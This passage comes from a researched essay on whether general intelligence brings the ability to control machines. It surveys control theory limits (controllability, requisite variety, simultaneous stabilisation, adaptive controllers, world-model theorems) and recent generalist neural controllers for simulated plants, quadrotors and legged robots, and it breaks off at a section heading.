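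Experienced operators of real machines have both kinds of knowledge. *Neural Networks for Modeling and Control of Particle Accelerators* (Edelen, Biedron and colleagues, 2016) describes how accelerator operators combine theory with memories of earlier settings and their results. They can often predict the effect of an adjustment they have never tried. But they do best with machines they know well. Even capable operators struggle when too many settings interact, or when some effects take much less than a second and others take hours.

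### Pilots and psychomotor ability

Pilot training tests people on real machines, although it also includes navigation, procedures and classroom work. In 1994, David Hunter and Eugene Burke combined 68 studies of pilot selection. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of only about 0.13 with success in training, compared with about 0.32 for tests of gross dexterity (larger movements of the arms and legs). The figure for general ability is hard to interpret because air forces had often used mental tests to choose the trainees, which restricted the range of ability among them.

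US Air Force researchers have argued that g matters more than this. In a 1994 study subtitled "not much more than g", Martha Olea and Malcolm Ree found that g was the best single predictor of how well pilots and navigators did in training. Adding measures of specific abilities and knowledge raised the correlation by only about 0.08 for pilots and 0.02 for navigators. The gain for pilots may reflect what they already knew about aviation, since the test included questions on it.

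*Psychomotor ability*, the skill of coordinating movements with what one sees, is related to g but partly separate from it. People with higher g tend to be somewhat better at following a moving target with a joystick, but psychologists cannot fully predict this skill from written tests. A person could therefore have high g and still be a clumsy pilot. Clumsiness matters more when controlling a system by hand than when controlling a refinery by typing in valve settings.

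The abilities that matter also change with practice. In 1954, Edwin Fleishman and Walter Hempel had 197 men practise a test in which they moved a stick and pedals to match patterns of lights. At first, men with better spatial and verbal abilities tended to do better. Later, these mental abilities mattered much less, and performance depended mostly on speed of movement and on something specific to the task.

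The psychologist Phillip Ackerman later found a similar shift in other skills, but only in tasks consistent enough to become automatic. If the task keeps changing in ways that people have to think about, general ability remains important. Someone who runs the same machine for years may eventually owe little of their skill to g, while someone who keeps moving to unfamiliar machines repeats the early stage of learning each time. So g should matter more for general-purpose control than for mastery of one machine, at least where the operator has time to think.

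## Could any controller run every machine?

The X-29's computers could control an aircraft that no pilot could, because they responded faster. Other limits apply to every controller, however fast or intelligent it is. Universal control covers only machines that at least one controller can run, so a machine that nothing can control isn't a counterexample. But some pairs of machines are easy to control separately, even though no single controller works for both.

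### Too few valves or gauges

Suppose an inlet pipe splits evenly between two identical tanks, so that its valve always raises both levels by the same amount. If one tank starts 10 centimetres higher, it stays 10 centimetres higher whatever the operator does. Engineers call a plant *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. This pair of tanks is not controllable, however clever the operator is, though adding a second valve would make it so.

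If each tank instead has its own valve, but the only gauge shows the sum of the two levels, a reading of 200 centimetres could mean 100 in each tank, or 190 in one and 10 in the other. Both cases will always produce the same readings if the operator makes the same adjustments, so she can't deduce which one she has. A plant is *observable* if its inputs and outputs are enough to work out its state. Rudolf Kalman introduced both concepts around 1960, along with tests that engineers can apply to the equations of a linear plant, meaning one whose response doubles when its inputs and starting state double.

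A plant can fail these tests and still be manageable. If a pipe connects the bottoms of the two tanks, the levels even out by themselves, so it no longer matters that the operator can't control or see the difference between them.

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby described another limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If a valve has only three settings, which add 0, 2 or 4 buckets of water an hour, and customers take any whole number from 0 to 5, holding the water level exactly would require six settings, one for each amount customers might take. With three, the operator can at best limit the hourly result to two outcomes, no change when demand is even and a loss of one bucket when it is odd.

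Ashby's *law of requisite variety* generalises this. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that different disturbances always have different outcomes if the response is the same. At least one response has to deal with D ÷ R or more disturbances, so there must be at least D ÷ R outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. The condition about outcomes is important because it doesn't hold for every system. A large reservoir, for example, may absorb most disturbances without any response. Chin and colleagues interpret requisite variety more broadly, as enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. This includes how often a system can intervene and whether its decisions use all the power it has.

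Intelligence can help an agent notice that it needs another valve or gauge, but every agent faces the same limit until someone installs one.

### Two plants that differ only in sign

Consider these two plants:

x′ = x + u

x′ = x − u

Here x is the error, x′ is how fast it changes and u is the input. With no input, both errors grow at a rate of 1 per second. The only difference is the direction in which the input pushes the error, as with a car whose steering wheel might be connected backwards.

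Each plant is easy to control separately. If the input is proportional to the error, so that u = −kx, the first plant becomes x′ = (1 − k)x, and its error shrinks if k is greater than 1. The second becomes x′ = (1 + k)x, and its error shrinks if k is less than −1. No value of k works for both. Making the input a nonlinear function of the error doesn't help, because when the error is positive, the input would have to be below −x for the first plant and above x for the second.

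A controller with memory can do more than this. It can add up past errors, for instance, or smooth its measurements. Every fixed linear controller of this kind has the form

u = −(n(s) ÷ d(s)) x

where n and d are polynomials and s stands for differentiation. The controller is *proper* if the degree of n is no higher than that of d, which means that it never has to calculate an exact derivative of what it measures. One can also scale n and d so that the highest power of s in d has a coefficient of 1. Combining the controller with each plant gives the *characteristic polynomials*, whose roots determine whether errors grow:

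- for x′ = x + u: (s − 1)d(s) + n(s)
- for x′ = x − u: (s − 1)d(s) − n(s)

The errors die away only if every root has a negative real part. A polynomial with such roots and a leading coefficient of 1 is a product of factors of the form s + a and (s + a)² + b², where a is positive. All these factors are positive when s is zero or more, so the polynomial is too. Both polynomials have a leading coefficient of 1, because n has a lower degree than (s − 1)d. If the controller stabilised both plants, both polynomials would therefore be positive at s = 1. But (s − 1)d is zero there, so the first polynomial equals n(1) and the second equals −n(1). These can't both be positive, so no proper linear controller stabilises both plants.

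The word "proper" is necessary. In theory, the improper controller u = −(x″ + 2x′ + 2x) stabilises both plants, since it gives x″ + 3x′ + x = 0 for the first and x″ + x′ + 3x = 0 for the second. But real instruments can't differentiate a signal twice without smoothing it. If there is enough smoothing to make the controller proper, the proof applies again, even if the smoothing lasts only a millionth of a second.

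*Simultaneous stabilisation* means finding one fixed linear controller that stabilises every plant on a list. An engineer can test exactly whether this is possible for two linear plants by constructing a third plant from them and checking whether a controller that is itself stable could stabilise it. The answer depends on how certain roots of the third plant's equations alternate along the number line. Vincent Blondel and Michel Gevers proved in the 1990s that, for three or more plants, no exact test can use only arithmetic and comparisons on the plants' coefficients.

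Agyei and Sarhadi (2026) write in *Generalist AI Control* that this approach is limited to plants that share certain structural properties, such as the same number of unstable poles (roughly, the number of independent ways an error can grow by itself). But this number alone is a poor guide to whether plants can share a controller. The two plants above each have one unstable pole, yet no single linear controller stabilises both. By contrast, u = −2x stabilises both x′ = x + u, which has one unstable pole, and x′ = −x + u, which has none.

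### A controller that finds the sign

An intelligent driver who wasn't sure about the steering would turn the wheel a little and watch what happened. The proof does not apply to her because she would not be a fixed linear controller. With the two plants above, she could try u = −2x for a tenth of a second. The error would either fall by 10% or rise by 35%, and she would know which plant she had.

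This is harder if she also doesn't know how fast the error grows or how strongly the input acts. The plant is then x′ = ax + bu, where a and b could be any numbers except that b is not zero. The control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every plant of this sort, as *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts. Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983). His approach leads to a remarkably short rule, which Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give as

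u = N(k)x, where k′ = x²

The number k is a running total of the squared error, so it increases as long as there is any error. N is a function, such as N(k) = k² cos k, that swings between positive and negative values so widely that its average from zero to k has no upper or lower bound as k grows. The controller therefore pushes in one direction, then the other, harder each time.

To see why this works, multiply the plant's equation by x. The rate at which x²/2 changes is then (a + bN(k))x², which is the same as (a + bN(k))k′. If k starts at zero, adding this up over time gives

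x²/2 = its starting value + ak + b × (area under N from 0 to k)

If k grew without limit, the last term would at some point make the right-hand side negative, whatever the sign of b. That is impossible, because x² can't be negative. So k must level off, which means the total squared error is finite and the error dies away.

The same equation gives the size of the error at each value of k. The table uses N(k) = k² cos k and an initial error of 1.

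| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(k) | 0 | 0.5 | −1.7 | −8.9 | −10.5 | 7.1 | 34.6 |
| Error if x′ = x + u | 1 | 1.9 | 2.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Error if x′ = x − u | 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The first plant needs N to be below −1. N falls below −1 before k reaches 2, and the error then dies away as k approaches 2.8. The second plant needs N to be above 1. N is at first positive but too small, then negative for a long stretch, and the error grows to about seven times its initial size before dying away as k approaches 6.1.

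On an aircraft, a seven-fold error could easily be fatal. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) explains that during this kind of search, if the command acts in the wrong direction, the system moves away from its intended path until the direction changes. Brogliato (1992) calls the behaviour of such schemes while they adapt "quite violent".

Measurement noise is another problem. The controller adds up the squares of its measurements, so if they never settle at zero, k keeps rising and N eventually returns to the wrong sign. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, showed in a simulation that a small, steady ripple in the measurements could destabilise the first plant in this way. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) mentions that Nussbaum's rule can also fail if the plant, like most real plants, has fast dynamics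 that its equation leaves out.

### How little a controller needs to know

Nussbaum's result covers only plants with a single state variable. In *Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (1985), the control theorist Bengt Mårtensson extended the idea to linear plants with any number of states, inputs and outputs. He assumed that the designer knows only the order of some fixed linear controller that would stabilise the plant. The *order* is the number of quantities the controller has to store. The designer doesn't need to know the controller itself, the sign of the input's effect or how complicated the plant is.

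Every fixed linear controller of a given order can be written as a table of numbers, which defines a point in a many-dimensional space. Mårtensson's controller searches this space along a curve that passes arbitrarily close to every point. It keeps moving while the plant's inputs and outputs are large and slows down as they die away. If one controller stabilises the plant, so do all those close enough to it, so the curve passes through stabilising regions repeatedly. Eventually the search moves through one of these regions slowly enough for the inputs and outputs to die away before it leaves, and it stops there. Mårtensson also explains how to search over the order when it is unknown.

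*Adaptive Stabilization Without High-Gain* (1986) presents "The Turing Machine of Universal Controllers", named after the abstract machine that can carry out any computation. The comparison seems apt, because the method comes very close to universal control within its class of linear plants.

This result is awkward evidence for a link between control and intelligence, though, because the method contains no insight into any plant and simply tries everything. Mårtensson called his 1985 controller "absolutely useless for every practical purpose", apart from proving that adaptive control is possible with so little knowledge. When Fu and Barmish simulated a controller of this type on x′ = x − u with an initial error of 1, the output peaked at 300,000. The error eventually died away, as the theorem guarantees, but a boiler or an aircraft would have been destroyed long before then.

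Fu and Barmish reduced the danger by assuming more knowledge. The designer knows a limit on the plant's complexity and a bounded set of plants that it must belong to. A finite list of controllers can then cover the whole set. The system tries one controller for a fixed time, checks whether the output is shrinking fast enough, and moves to the next if it is not. They proved that the error stays within a fixed multiple of its initial size and shrinks exponentially. But that multiple can be large, because their proof multiplies together the growth allowed under each controller on the list. If each wrong controller could triple the error, ten in a row could multiply it by 59,049. A short list, or one that starts with the most likely candidates, is therefore much safer, and experience with similar machines can help the designer make one.

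### No room to experiment

Nussbaum's and Mårtensson's results also assume that the input can be as large as necessary, but real valves and rudders have limits. Suppose the input in x′ = x ± u can't exceed 1 in either direction. Once the error is above 1, even the strongest correct input can't stop it from growing.

Now suppose the error starts at 0.9 and measurements arrive 0.2 seconds late. A controller that knows the sign can push the right way immediately. After 0.2 seconds it will have reduced the error to 0.88, and it can then bring the error the rest of the way down.

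A controller that doesn't know the sign has to choose its first 0.2 seconds of input before it receives any evidence of which plant it has. Without any input, the error would grow to 0.9 × e^0.2, or about 1.1, in that time. Any input that reduces the error in one plant increases it by the same amount in the other, so the error rises above 1 in at least one of the two plants before the evidence arrives.

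This argument assumes nothing about the controller, which could be nonlinear, adaptive or arbitrarily intelligent. Each plant has a controller that would save it, but no single controller is guaranteed to save both. Universal control at the first attempt is therefore impossible, even for two very simple plants. However, the argument doesn't apply to an agent that has read the manual, sees a label on the controls or gets a second try. It also doesn't rule out that a general intelligence can *learn* to control almost any machine, as long as the machine allows some safe experiments or somebody else has already done them.

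### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* seem to undermine even this weaker claim. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for a good option in a finite set by testing options one at a time, without repeats. All such algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible assignment of results to options is equally likely. An earlier theorem by Wolpert applies similar reasoning to learning from examples.

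Suppose a control panel has ten switches, each of which either raises or lowers a water level. There are 2^10, or 1,024, such panels, all equally likely. After an operator has tried nine switches, two panels still fit her observations, one in which the tenth switch raises the level and one in which it lowers it. Since these two are equally likely, no learning method can predict the tenth switch better than chance.

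But engineers don't design machines at random, and physical regularities make some machines far more likely than others. For example, opening a valve further usually lets more water through. Suppose a valve has 101 positions and exactly one gives the desired flow. If the flow at each position were random, the operator would need 51 trials on average to find the right position. If the flow increases with each position, she can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each trial, so she needs at most seven.

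The equal weighting is therefore the crucial assumption. Legg and Hutter's score doesn't satisfy it, because it gives more weight to simpler environments. The theorems also cover only the number of trials, not the time they take or the damage they cause, which are usually the main drawbacks of a trial on a real machine.

The theorems do imply that a general learner's success depends on its assumptions matching the machines it meets. The halving method would fail on a valve whose flow rose and fell unpredictably. The usual assumption that a high water level calls for less water is wrong when the water in a boiler swells. General-purpose control is possible to the extent that machines share structure a controller can exploit, and the theorems can't determine how much they share.

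### Does a good controller contain a model?

One reason to expect a general intelligence to be good at control is that it can build models of how things work. Several theorems connect models with control, and the most famous is the *good regulator theorem*, from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

Conant and Ashby proved much less than this. They considered a regulator that observes the system's state and acts to make the outcome as predictable as possible (in technical terms, to minimise its entropy). If such a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways, and these lead to different outcomes, it could do better by choosing one consistently. If they lead to the same outcome, the variation is unnecessary. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state in the same way, and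 Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the original theorem covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. A more serious weakness is that the "model" may contain almost no information. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show that it could assign the same action to every state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Some papers still accept the strong version, that effective regulation requires an internal model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for instance, does so and counts a thermostat as having such a model.

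Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers every good regulator in their set-up, including one that can't observe the whole state. They define a good regulator as one that, from some starting states, keeps itself and its environment within an acceptable set of states forever. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives new readings. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open without sensing anything, and an observer can interpret it as having one unchanging belief, that the door is in an acceptable state and will remain so.

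Their theorem also holds in reverse, but the reverse version starts from an agent whose model is correct and whose actions, according to that model, keep it within the acceptable states. Because this assumes the agent already knows what to do, it doesn't show that having a model is enough for control.

### What a controller has to know about disturbances

The *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, is more specific and more useful to engineers. If a linear controller is to eliminate the effect of a certain type of disturbance completely, and keep doing so when the plant changes slightly, it must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate that type of disturbance.

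Suppose the hose lowers the water tank's level by 2 centimetres a minute, and the operator opens the valve enough to raise it by 0.5 centimetres a minute for each centimetre it is low. The level settles 4 centimetres below the mark, where the extra inflow matches what the hose removes. To eliminate this error, she has to add up the error over time and keep opening the valve as the total grows. Once the error reaches zero, the total stays constant, as the disturbance does, and holds the valve in the right position. A disturbance that rises and falls regularly, such as a wave, requires the controller to include an oscillator at the same frequency.

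This kind of model is very limited. It describes the disturbance but not the tank, and the operator could follow the rule without knowing why it works. The operator needs the running total because the rule must cope with small changes. An operator who knew the hose's exact flow and the valve's exact effect could cancel one with the other without keeping a total.

### World models in general agents

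Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other. A *world model* is an approximate list of these probabilities.

Goals can have several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. An agent in this framework has a maximum *depth* n, the longest sequence of steps it can handle, and a failure rate δ. If δ is 0.1, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 90% of the best possible agent's. Richens and colleagues prove that somebody who could see only how the agent chooses its actions could estimate each probability P in the environment with an error of at most

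√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to make the agent choose between two goals that cannot both be met. Suppose a valve sometimes sticks. One goal could be that it opens at most 60 times in 100 attempts, and the other that it opens more than 60 times. A good agent will pursue the more likely outcome. Repeating this with other numbers shows where the agent switches goals, which reveals roughly how often the valve opens.

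If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is 0.25 at a depth of 10 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. The error can be much larger relative to the probability when an event is rare. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the maximum error at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability. An agent could therefore qualify as highly competent in this sense while badly misjudging the risk of a rare event, such as a boiler bursting.

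Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's conditions. Even so, the method recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. The original proof requires the agent to see its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it, and to less general agents.

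A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a model. It can choose the best action in every state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. So making a good correction at each moment doesn't show that a device understands the machine.

### From a model to control

These theorems show that a competent controller has some sort of model. The claim that general intelligence brings control of machines depends on the reverse, that a system with a good model will be a competent controller. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn a world model and still perform badly, for example because it makes mistakes in planning, but they argue that an accurate world model is in principle enough to find a good strategy for any well-defined goal. Finding that strategy takes computation, though, and their environment doesn't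 change while the agent is choosing an action. In the critical tracking task, people know exactly how the marker behaves but lose control because they respond too late.

Designing a controller from a model works only under certain conditions. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises when a controller with an internal model can robustly keep a nonlinear plant on target. Certain equations that describe the required input must have smooth solutions, and any motion left inside the plant while its output is on target must die away by itself. The controller must also be able to infer enough of the plant's state from its measurements. Even then, the guarantee may hold only if the plant starts near the target.

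The model must also match the machine being controlled. The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns new goals in an environment the agent has already mastered, whereas a new machine is a new environment. They compare their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt on agents that adapt to changed environments, and conclude that adapting requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, including knowledge of which variables affect which. An agent that can bring a familiar boiler to any pressure on request therefore has a good model of that boiler, but may lack the causal knowledge to run it after an engineer has rearranged the pipes.

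## Can one learned controller run many different machines?

An agent that runs one boiler well may need a lot of new knowledge to run a different machine. One way to supply that knowledge is to train a neural network on many machines and hope that what it learns carries over. A *policy* is a rule that turns measurements into control inputs. If a single policy runs several different machines without anyone retuning it for each, it is a *generalist controller*.

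Most of these networks can only control machines. If they can still control a wide range of them, then such broad control doesn't require general intelligence. General intelligence could still entail broad control, and how these networks achieve it is a clue to what a generally intelligent agent would need to do the same.

### Gato and the random walkers

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early example of a single network that could caption images, chat, play Atari games and control robots. It had about 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned control by imitating recordings of experts, most of them other programs. Gato reached at least half the expert's score on about 450 of its 604 tasks, but it had trained on those tasks, so the result is little evidence of how well it would control a new machine.

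Schubert, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control*, trained networks with Gato's design on up to 10,000 simulated bodies. The bodies were built at random from jointed limbs and had to move forwards at 1 metre a second. The researchers then tested the networks on ten bodies that were not in the training set.

The researchers used each network in two ways. As a policy, it chose the movements directly, which hardly worked on the new bodies, even though each run began with an example of optimal behaviour. As a model, it only predicted what the body would do. A separate program generated random sequences of movements, used the network to predict the likely result of each, carried out the first movement of the best sequence and then repeated the process. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. With the larger network, this method earned about half of the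 maximum reward.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that learning how a body responds is easier than learning how it should move. Some of the bodies in their study do best by walking like a centipede and others by rolling, so a good policy for one may be useless for another that looks similar. This supports the idea that a general agent benefits from modelling how machines respond rather than memorising actions.

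But planning with a model takes time. The smaller network predicts about 500 numbers a second on one chip. For a machine with ten gauges, comparing 64 plans of 20 steps each means predicting 12,800 numbers, which would take about 26 seconds. That delay would be acceptable for the water tank, but a real walking robot would fall over before the planning finished.

Similarity to the training machines also matters. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on 80 varied simulations and then gave it a cart that has to balance a hinged pole, which was unlike any of them. The network couldn't control the cart until they trained it further on recordings of the cart, but this took 100 to 1,000 times less data than training a network from scratch. The network did better when its original training included carts with two and three poles.

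### One network for 25 plants

Agyei and Sarhadi returned to imitation, with more varied plants and a much smaller network. Their Generalist Controller runs 25 simulated plants, including coupled water tanks, a chemical reactor, a building's heating system, an underwater vehicle and the pitching motion of a Boeing 747. For each plant, they first designed a conventional controller by the *linear quadratic integral* (LQI) method, which finds the best compromise between small errors and small inputs, and keeps a running total of the error. They recorded 314,630 demonstrations of these controllers responding to sudden changes of target, and trained the network to choose the same inputs.

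The plants have two, three or four state variables, but the network always takes four, so zeros fill any empty places (*padding*). A *mask* of ones and zeros marks which values are real, such as 1, 1, 0, 0 for a plant with two variables. The network also receives the target and a label that identifies the plant, and it works from the last eight sets of readings.

The final stage is a *mixture of experts*. Three small networks each propose the next few inputs, and another part of the network decides how much weight to give each proposal:

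input = α₁ × first proposal + α₂ × second proposal + α₃ × third proposal

The weights α add up to 1 and depend on the recent readings, the target and the label. The experts specialise during training, without anyone assigning them to particular plants. In a version with five experts, one of them received 98% of the weight for the Boeing and 95% for a small quadrotor (a drone with four propellers). With only one expert, the error on the quadrotor was nearly 70 times as large.

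The paper gives two figures for the network's size, approximately 100,000 parameters and 59,180. Either is tiny compared with Gato.

The table compares *settling times*, which measure how long the output takes to stay close to a new target.

| Plant | Plant-specific controller (seconds) | Generalist Controller (seconds) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable plant | 5.05 | 6.35 | +26% |
| Chemical reactor | 2.20 | 2.25 | +2% |
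| Hydraulic actuator | 8.15 | 7.80 | −4% |
| Underwater vehicle | 4.25 | 5.10 | +20% |
| Boeing 747 | 2.85 | 2.35 | −18% |
| Two masses joined by a spring | 7.25 | 9.50 | +31% |
| Quadrotor | 4.05 | 5.55 | +37% |

The Generalist Controller is about 13% slower on average, a modest drawback of using one network. However, the unstable plant is not a severe test, because its errors grow at a rate of 1 per second, about a fifth of the X-29's rate in its worst flight conditions.

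Agyei and Sarhadi also tested conditions missing from the training data. The network had trained only on sudden jumps in the target, but it could follow targets that rose and fell in a wave. In another test, the researchers limited the force on the two masses, which normally peaks at about 1.35 units. With a limit of 0.5, the LQI controller swung back and forth before settling, while the network followed the target with little overshoot. With a limit of 0.25, the LQI controller became unstable, but the network kept control.

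This comparison probably overstates the network's advantage. An LQI controller keeps a running total of the error, so it is prone to *windup*, in which the total keeps growing while the input is stuck at its limit and the controller later overshoots. A fairer test would have given the LQI controller one of the standard remedies for windup. The network uses only eight sets of readings, so it can't build up a large total, which may be why it did better. But this short memory should be a disadvantage against a steady disturbance, such as the hose at the water tank, where a running total helps.

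Finally, the network controlled the altitude of a real Crazyflie quadrotor, which weighs a few tens of grams. The quadrotor flew much as it had in simulation, even though the network had no further training and the simulation left out sensor noise and delays. This is good evidence that the network can cope with a real machine, but the Crazyflie was one of the 25 training plants, so the test doesn't show whether the network can control new machines.

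The network needs the label to identify which plant it is running, and Agyei and Sarhadi state that it can't run a plant outside its training set. It handles only plants with one input and one output, and nobody has proved that it will keep them stable.

The label makes the task much easier because it identifies the connected plant, even when two plants differ only in sign. An engineer could get the same breadth by storing the 25 original controllers and switching between them. An LQI controller for a plant with four state variables and one input needs only five numbers, so the whole collection would need at most 125. The network would have an advantage over this collection if its experience helped it learn a 26th plant more quickly, but Agyei and Sarhadi didn't test this.

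In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 15 simulated linear systems, then briefly on 13 others, including a fluid tank, an inverted pendulum and a Segway. Its inputs are the last 13 sets of readings and the penalty weights for errors and control inputs, with no label or equations for the system. In the median run, its total penalty was 0.022% above the theoretical minimum on the original systems and 0.19% above on the new ones. The Segway was the hardest, at 4.4%, but none of the 9,675 test runs became unstable.

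These results don't show that the network can run a new plant immediately. It learns by imitating optimal control, so the extra training requires examples of optimal control for the new plant. The network also needs the typical size and spread of each plant's readings, which partly replace the label. The simulations had no noise, which makes it much easier to infer a plant's dynamics from 13 sets of readings.

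### Controllers that infer the plant

Other researchers want a controller that can run a new plant without extra training. They use *in-context learning*, in which a network adapts to recent data without changing its parameters. A language model does this when it picks up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. In control, the examples are recent measurements and inputs.

In *One controller to rule them all*, Busetto, Breschi and colleagues (2025) trained one controller for many versions of a simulated industrial evaporator, which concentrates a liquid by boiling off some of it. The simulation has 19 constants, such as heat capacities and flow rates, and they varied each by up to 5% to create the different evaporators. The network receives only past errors and inputs. Its last layer has the same three terms as an ordinary process controller, so it doesn't have to learn this rule. Training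 took about six days.

They tested the network on 20 new evaporators against two controllers that plan ahead using equations. One had the true constants for each evaporator, which nobody would have in practice, and the other estimated them from 1,000 measurements. When these controllers planned five seconds ahead, the network beat both. When they planned ten seconds ahead, the controller with the true constants beat the network, but the network still beat the one with estimates, except in roughly the first ten seconds. The network took about 3 milliseconds to choose an input, compared with 1 to 10 seconds for the others.

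The network did worse at the start because it needed data from the evaporator to infer which one it was controlling. Ten seconds of mediocre control does little harm to an evaporator, but in that time an unstable plant with limited inputs might become impossible to stabilize.

*How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (Smith, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on two unstable machines, the cart with a pole and the *acrobot*. For the cart, the masses of the cart and pole and the length of the pole were unknown. The network first received up to 50 readings, or 1.25 seconds, of the pole swinging freely, then had to swing it upright and balance it. The acrobot is a two-part arm that hangs like a gymnast from a bar and has a motor only at the middle joint.

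| Machines tested | Network after 50 or more readings | Controller designed for the average machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, within the training range | 86% | 78% |
| Acrobot, within the training range | 74% | 26% |
| Acrobot, outside the training range | 22% | 1% |

The figures are the shares of machines that each controller stabilised. On the cart, the controller for the average machine does almost as well as the network without identifying which machine it is running, so most of the 86% is not evidence of adaptation. The acrobot results are stronger evidence of adaptation, although the network still failed on about a quarter of machines like those it had trained on.

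Smith and colleagues also found that a fully trained network could stabilise some machines after a single reading. One reading isn't enough to determine three unknown quantities, so the network must have memorised a default response that works for many machines, rather than identifying the one it was controlling. An LSTM, an older type of network, did about as well overall, so the results don't depend much on the design used in language models.

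The network also can't determine how hard to push by watching the cart and pole before it starts pushing. If both masses double, the cart and pole move in exactly the same way when nothing pushes the cart, but each push has half the effect. This matters little when the total mass varies only between 3.1 and 5 kilograms, as in training. With a much wider range, the first push could be badly wrong.

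When Smith and colleagues trained the network only on undisturbed demonstrations from expert controllers, it stabilised just 5% of the carts within the training range, because the demonstrations didn't show how to recover from a small error. Adding random disturbances to the demonstrations raised the share to 86%.

These tests were all in simulation, but *Learning Nonlinear Systems In-Context* (Jian, Dai and Yu, 2026) applied in-context learning to real electric motors. A network trained on artificial systems adapted to unfamiliar combinations of motor and load from a handful of examples. It outperformed conventional controllers and a method based on the motors' physics. However, the network did *feedforward* control, which calculates an input from the desired movement without waiting for errors. This is easier than stabilising an unstable machine, because small prediction errors don't compound.

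### Ten real quadrotors

The best evidence from real unstable machines comes from quadrotors. Quadrotors vary widely, and even a new propeller or battery can require retuning a conventional controller. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) randomly generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors and trained a separate policy for each by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with rewards. They trained a single network to imitate all 1,000. The network has only 2,084 parameters, so it can run on the cheap chip inside a small drone.

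Eschmann and colleagues used the same network, without retraining, to fly ten real quadrotors, none of which was among the simulated ones. They weighed from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and differed in their motors, frames and propellers. On a fast figure-of-eight course, a Crazyflie's typical distance from its target was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 for a policy that other researchers had trained specifically for that model. Across all the aircraft, errors on that course ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 metres. The researchers report distances rather than success rates, so the results can't be compared directly with the percentages for the cart and the acrobot.

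The network adapts using its memory of how the aircraft responded to earlier commands. Nobody trained it to estimate a quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio, but a simple formula could recover this ratio from the network's internal state, explaining about 95% of the variation. The network also adapts quickly. In one test, a person flew a quadrotor at 4.5 metres a second and then switched the network on mid-flight. The network had no record of the aircraft's earlier movements, but it brought the aircraft under control in time to prevent a crash.

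It could handle some conditions beyond its training, such as a flexible frame or a mixture of two- and three-bladed propellers. In a simulator, it flew a quadrotor whose thrust was 12 times its weight, compared with a maximum of 5 times in training, but with a substantial error in height. Delay was a problem, as it is for human pilots. Some of the aircraft bobbed up and down, and delaying the speed measurements by 10 to 30 milliseconds reproduced this in simulation.

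The network seems to adapt to a new quadrotor faster than a person adapts to a new car, but it had far more practice. The 1,000 original policies each trained for a million steps. At 100 steps a second, they together flew nearly 2,800 hours in simulation, more than the 1,500 hours a US airline pilot normally needs for a full licence. They could also crash repeatedly without damaging anything.

Bo Ai and colleagues reported a similar result for legged robots in 2025. A policy trained on about 1,000 simulated bodies could control two real robots it had not trained on, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid Unitree H1. Training on more bodies helped more than collecting more data from the same ones. These bodies vary more than quadrotors do, but people still chose the range of bodies and built the simulator.

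So a network with very little other intelligence can control unfamiliar machines, as long as they resemble the ones it trained on. It may not even be possible to connect it to other kinds of machine. The quadrotor network takes 22 numbers that describe a flying body and its last commands, and it produces four motor commands. It has no input for a water gauge, so someone would have to redesign and retrain it before it could fill a tank.

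## How well do general-purpose AI models control machines today?

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, can be connected to many kinds of machine, while the quadrotor network works with only one. They accept text and images, so an engineer can describe any gauge to them and turn their replies into commands for any valve or motor. They can also write essays and computer programs, so their success or failure at controlling machines is better evidence about general intelligence than the performance of a network that can do nothing else.

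### Four ways to control a robot

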